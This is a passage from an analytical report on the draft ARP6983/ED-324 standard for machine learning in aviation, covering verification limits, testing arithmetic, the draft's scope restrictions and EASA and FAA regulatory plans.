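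The practical ceiling of a few thousand neurons that *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives for formal verification is too low as a general rule. The benchmarks in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include VGG-16, an image classifier with more than 100 million parameters. But proofs about image networks typically cover small changes to one picture. Proving that a detector tolerates slight noise in one runway photograph is much easier than proving that it recognises every runway. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

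They also point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network uses rounded arithmetic. The deployed network may therefore break a rule that a tool has proved for the mathematical model when an input is close to the boundary between two answers. Applying a proof about the trained model to the equipment requires evidence of semantics preservation.

Clavière, of Collins Aerospace, describes a method for models with only a few inputs, all within known limits. It repeatedly divides the input space into smaller regions and uses formal verification to bound the model's error. The method suits a function of altitude and speed, but an image has too many pixels to divide this way.

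Christensen and colleagues checked every input on a grid for their two systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Each system has a finite table of situations with the correct advice for each one. They trained networks on the whole table, ran them on every entry and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. The software checks this list of corrections, called a safety net, before it uses the network. On average, the networks alone were right for 99.65% of entries in HCAS and 97.77% in VCAS, and the safety net raises both to 100%.

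This guarantee applies only at the grid points. Aircraft also fly between them, where the software gives the advice for the nearest point, which may not be the best for the aircraft's actual position. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu covered continuous regions by formal proof, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Both versions also need a table of correct answers, and no such table exists for photographs of runways.

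Christensen and colleagues base their memory savings on a comparison of their HCAS and VCAS systems, at 4.76 and 222.83 MiB, with a 4 GiB table for ACAS X, which they acknowledge covers far more situations. A plain table with one byte of advice for each grid point would need only about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS (author's calculation), less than the networks and safety nets combined. A more compact format they propose would cut VCAS to about 20 MiB. The study is therefore better evidence for exhaustive checking than for using a neural network in these two systems.

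### Model errors in the safety assessment

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the system safety assessment stays largely the same. The difference is that a model makes errors even when nothing has broken. If a runway detector's requirements allow it to miss 1% of runways, a miss is acceptable behaviour for the model, and the rest of the system has to handle it.

In their August 2025 slides on Draft 7, SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This makes sense only if "correct" means that the model stays within its error limits. Safety engineers still have to account for errors within those limits in their assessment.

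Engineers also have to convert errors per image, which tests of a detector often give, into the probability of a dangerous event per flight hour or per landing, which a safety assessment requires. Missing the runway in one image in a hundred may be harmless if the detector finds it in the next image, a fraction of a second later. But fog can make the detector miss the runway in every image in a row, which is dangerous, so engineers cannot multiply the error rates of successive images as if the errors were independent.

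### Whether process and tests are enough

A sceptic could accept all these methods and still object that following a process and passing tests does not show that a model is safe. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related concern at the FAA, which thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how companies develop a model and too little on evaluating the deployed result. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to input changes and the statistical confidence in its output, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

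More testing of the finished system would help, but testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. If each independent trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 5%, which requires about 3/p trials without a failure. To show a rate below one in 100,000 per hour, roughly the ceiling for major failures on large aircraft, a developer would need 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous operation (author's calculation). A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours. Repeated flights to the same runway in the same weather would not count as independent trials.

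The same calculation applies to conventional software, but there regulators can also rely on reviews and traceability. Those methods cannot reveal a mistake in a network's parameters, so the objection is stronger for machine learning. Learning assurance instead relies on checks of the data and training, and aviation has little experience of how well those checks predict behaviour in service.

The joint committee replies that developers should argue for safety at the level of the whole system. The slides state that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". System engineers decide how well the model must perform and how much error they can accept, and they can add other equipment to catch dangerous errors. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, covers one such approach,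 run-time assurance, which monitors a system while it operates. The report also concludes that engineers need better ways to manage the uncertainty in models.

System-level protection reduces the risk, but the developer still has to show that it works. Suppose a runway detector gives a dangerously wrong position on one approach in 1,000, and a separate check must catch 99 of every 100 such errors. One dangerous error would then get through in every 100,000 approaches, on average. To show with 95% confidence that the check meets its target, testers would need about 300 of these detector errors, and the check would have to catch them all. Collecting that many errors would take about 300,000 approaches, the same number needed to test the whole system directly (author's calculation).

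The check therefore reduces testing only if engineers can gain confidence in it by other means. They could feed it simulated errors or build it from conventional software simple enough to analyse, such as a program that compares the detector's position with one from satellite navigation. The committee's argument is convincing where an independent source like this exists. It is much weaker where engineers chose machine learning because nothing else could do the job, as with the drone detector. The draft limits the possible harm by excluding any ML constituent that the hazard assessment places above level C or its ground equivalents.

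## The 2025 draft, its limits and its path to publication

Draft 7, which the joint committee was circulating in August 2025, covers equipment on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic systems on the ground. SAE International and EUROCAE list three limits on the machine learning that issue 1 accepts. Developers must train the model by supervised learning, its parameters must not change in service, and it must not need an assurance level above DAL C in the air, or AL 3 or SWAL 2 on the ground. On both ground scales, lower numbers are stricter.

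The limits apply independently. Issue 1 would exclude a network that learned to land a drone by trial and error in a simulator, because it did not learn from labelled examples. It would do so even if engineers froze the network before delivery and used it only where a failure would be minor.

### Why only supervised learning

Labels give developers a right answer to compare with the model's answer. For instance, developers could not check whether the helicopter weight estimator stays within its error limits without knowing the true weights.

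In unsupervised learning, an algorithm looks for patterns in unlabelled data. It might learn what normal engine vibration looks like and flag anything unusual. Developers can test such a model, but without labels they need another way to decide which of its alarms are false.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The model's choices determine which situations it encounters, so developers have no fixed dataset to compare with the operational design domain before training starts. They also have to show that the reward captures what the aircraft should do and that the simulator resembles real flight.

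Many of the draft's methods would need rethinking before they applied to the other techniques, though this doesn't make those techniques unsafe. Bezzecchi and colleagues similarly say that EASA's early guidance concentrated on supervised learning because industry uses it widely and understands it better.

### Why only frozen models

Test results for a model h_θ apply only to the parameters θ it had when it was tested. If the model keeps learning after delivery, θ changes to θ′, and the aircraft carries an untested model, h_θ′. The new model may be better on average but worse on some rare input that matters. A formal proof about h_θ does not carry over to h_θ′, and neither does the comparison between the trained model and the code on the aircraft.

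In-service experience is also harder to use as evidence if models keep learning. A fleet of 300 aircraft with the same frozen model, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take four months to log the 300,000 failure-free hours that show a failure rate below one per 100,000 hours (author's calculation). If each aircraft's model kept learning from its own flights, the fleet would soon have 300 different models. Each model would take a century to log those hours alone, and would change many times during that period.

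In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA makes the same distinction between "learned" AI, which is fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's initial approvals will focus on learned AI.

A manufacturer could try to get around the problem by proving that every model within a range of parameters is safe, and letting the parameters change only within that range. But engineers already struggle to prove useful properties of a single large network. This limit is the best justified of the three.

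A manufacturer can still improve a frozen model by collecting more data, retraining the model on the ground and delivering a new version. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under EASA's guidance, even a new computer or development environment calls for an impact analysis to decide which assurance objectives the manufacturer must revisit. The earlier approval does not carry over automatically. Retraining changes the model itself, so the manufacturer should expect to repeat at least the model's verification and the checks on its implementation. The requirements, the operating conditions and much of the data could stay the same.

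Suppose developers retrain a runway detector because it failed on certain test images, then test the new version on the same images. They have now used the test set to tune the model, so a good score no longer shows how well the detector will work on runways it has not seen. They would need new test images, at least for the conditions that prompted the change.

### Why nothing above level C

SAE International and EUROCAE present the cap as a guard against "novelty uncertainties". EASA has adopted the same cap for its first approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's cap to the lack of operational experience with machine learning and of accepted assurance techniques. They expect EASA to revisit the cap as the techniques improve.

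The amount of testing required is another reason for a cap. For large aircraft, the usual limit is about one hazardous failure in ten million flight hours and one catastrophic failure in a billion. Demonstrating those rates by testing alone would take about 30 million and 3 billion hours, respectively, without a failure. Three billion hours is roughly 340,000 years of continuous operation (author's calculation). Nobody can test conventional software for that long either, but its developers can also rely on traceability.

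The cap may be slightly less strict than it looks, because it applies to the item that contains the model. ARP4754 sometimes lets engineers give an item a lower level than the function it serves, but only if independent equipment would stop the item's errors from causing the function to fail. A level C network might therefore contribute to a more critical function if it had an independent conventional backup. EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a network is a small part of a larger system.

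### What the limits cost

The cap on assurance levels excludes a network that moves an airliner's flight controls or generates a pilot's main attitude display. A runway detector might qualify if it gave pilots an extra cue in clear weather, but probably not if it steered an automatic landing in fog.

The draft's limits affect uncrewed aircraft the most. If no pilot were there to judge the advice of Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude tool, engineers would have to repeat the tool's hazard assessment and might well assign it a level above D. A small drone flying over empty land could still qualify because its failure would endanger few people, but many of the functions needed to fly passengers without a pilot could not.

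Large language models also don't fit well under supervised learning from labelled examples. They learn mostly by predicting the next word of unlabelled text, and companies often train them further with reinforcement learning. Issue 1 therefore offers no obvious route to certification for a cockpit assistant built on such a model.

These drawbacks look modest for the next few years. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) expects near-term uses of AI to be "incremental rather than dramatic", mainly supporting human decisions and finding patterns in large datasets. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a typical example, a tool from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information and compare options while the pilot remains in charge. It was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition EASA held in September 2026. Regulators can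 gain experience with tools like this before they consider anything more critical.

The committee's caution is therefore reasonable for a first issue, but it would be harder to defend if no second issue followed within a decade.

The draft's omission of human factors and information security is more awkward, because both matter for the low-risk products that issue 1 does cover. An advisory tool gets a low assurance level on the assumption that somebody will notice bad advice. EASA warns that operators may trust AI too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. If pilots stop checking a tool because it is nearly always right, that assumption no longer holds. Security matters because an attacker could change a model's behaviour by altering its training images, without changing any code.

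The joint committee gave security and human factors separate subgroups. WG-114 approved the security subgroup only in July 2025, three months after the first ballot on the standard closed. In August that subgroup was still writing its charter, while the human factors subgroup had a charter and was planning to select use cases and identify concerns. EUROCAE's WG-114 web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives 31 December 2026 as the target date for a report from each subgroup. Both reports are assessments of concerns, so they are unlikely to give developers objectives to meet.

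### Ballots, consultation and a moving date

SAE's committee closed its first ballot on the draft on 7 April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, which members were still working through in August. EUROCAE opened its 45-day public consultation on 1 August. According to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), people from outside the organisation could register to read the draft and comment on it.

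That notice gave the title as "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI". The committee's slides from the same month already used a different title, and by October 2026 it had become "Development and Assurance considerations for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment implemented with Machine Learning". The new title is more accurate because Issue 1 covers one kind of machine learning, not AI in general, and because regulators decide on certification approval. The change from "process standard" to "considerations" need not mean a weaker standard, since "considerations" also appears in the full title of DO-178C, which the whole industry follows.

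The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026. Neither organisation appears to have announced whether it took place or its result. In EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), WG-114 reported "strong alignment on the technical content" after intensive work on the consultation comments. EUROCAE's Dublin symposium in April 2026 included a panel called "The first AI Standard is on its Way", with speakers from Airbus, Thales, Collins Aerospace, EASA and the engineering firm Anzen. According to EUROCAE (2026), the panel agreed that ED-324 accommodates the "adaptive and data-driven nature of AI". Issue 1 does cover data-driven models, but it excludes those that adapt in service.

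The publication date kept moving. In mid-2025, an earlier version of EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page gave the end of that year, and three later dates followed:

| Target for issue 1 | Where the target appeared |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Web page of WG-114, shortly before July 2025 (EUROCAE) |
| June 2026 | Slides, August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Annual report for 2025 (EUROCAE) |
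| 31 December 2026 | Web page of WG-114, late October 2026 (EUROCAE) |

The target slipped by a year in about 16 months. The annual report came out in June 2026 but describes a consultation that ended in March as still open, so the third-quarter target was probably already some months old.

The August 2025 schedule allowed about three months between the second ballot and publication. That was optimistic, because members had already spent four months on comments from the first ballot without finishing. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, and there was no sign of publication by early December.

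### What the regulators have proposed

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. A Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) is a draft that EASA publishes for comment before changing its rules. This one responds to the EU AI Act, which sets general requirements for high-risk AI and amends European aviation law to make the two consistent.

Ryan summarises the proposal as general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

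EASA sorts AI systems into levels by the role they leave to people. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it works with a person and may decide or act under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation with little or no human intervention. These levels differ from assurance levels, which depend on the harm a failure could do. A Level 1 assistant could still need a high assurance level if a pilot had no time to check its advice. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes safety impact as an additional criterion for adjusting assurance requirements.

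According to EUROCAE, the NPA refers to the draft of ED-324 in connection with AI assurance. This suggests that EASA sees a place for the standard in its rules. But both documents are unfinished, and EASA would still have to accept a published edition of ED-324.

Even if fully accepted, the standard would cover only part of what EASA proposes. The NPA includes human factors and ethics, and it extends to unsupervised learning. A company could follow issue 1 fully and still need other evidence for the human factors requirements. For unsupervised models, the standard has no method for meeting EASA's specifications.

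EASA's exploratory guidance goes further. On 3 June 2026, it published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules or logic) and Level 3 applications, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Companies can use the paper to see what EASA is likely to ask for, but it doesn't give them an agreed industry method for providing it.

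Meanwhile, EASA has based special conditions for individual projects on its concept papers. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of the year.

The FAA started with individual applications and left broader standards for later. In its roadmap, it calls for introducing AI step by step, starting with less critical functions, and suggests gaining experience with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It prefers existing methods unless they are clearly insufficient. Some of this case-by-case work is reusable, because the Issue Paper that the FAA agreed with Collins for the cruising-altitude tool can support approvals under several FAA equipment standards.

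The roadmap also supports industry standards, and the FAA is a full member of EUROCAE, according to EUROCAE's *Technical Work Programme* (2025). None of this commits the FAA to ARP6983. The agency is concerned that the draft requires too little evaluation of the finished model, so it could accept the standard with extra conditions on testing, for instance in an advisory circular. If EASA attached different conditions, a company selling in both markets would again have to prepare some of its evidence twice.

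EUROCAE describes its standards as "aiming to be recognised" as acceptable means of compliance. That aim is realistic for ED-324 because regulators have helped to write it. Until they judge that the finished text satisfies their rules, an applicant could propose it as the means of compliance for a single project, through an Issue Paper or special condition. The applicant and regulator would still have to negotiate, but they could start from a common list of objectives.

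The delay to the standard may therefore matter less in Europe than the missed dates suggest. Even if ED-324 had appeared in June 2026, EASA would not yet have finished its general rules or the second proposal, which applies them to aircraft and air traffic systems.

### Companion reports and reinforcement learning

The joint committee published a taxonomy of AI terms, ER-027 / AIR6987, in December 2024. EUROCAE lists three more reports for 30 June 2027: one with supporting information for ED-324, one on use cases, and one on reinforcement learning and the gaps it exposes in the standard.

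The use cases may matter most to companies applying issue 1. An engineer who has to show that a dataset is representative, with no prescribed method, will want an example of a convincing answer. In August 2025, the committee planned to publish the use-case report in the second quarter of 2026, around the same time as the standard. The report is now due a year later, so early users may have to work without it.

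Issue 2 is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, but it has no public target date. The gap analysis is a first step, like the Statement of Concerns that SAE published in April 2021. If issue 1 appears at the end of 2026, it will have followed that report by five years and eight months. The same interval after June 2027 would put issue 2 in early 2033 (author's calculation). Issue 2 should take less time, because much of issue 1 will still apply to a model that was trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. None of the listed reports is about models that continue to learn in service.
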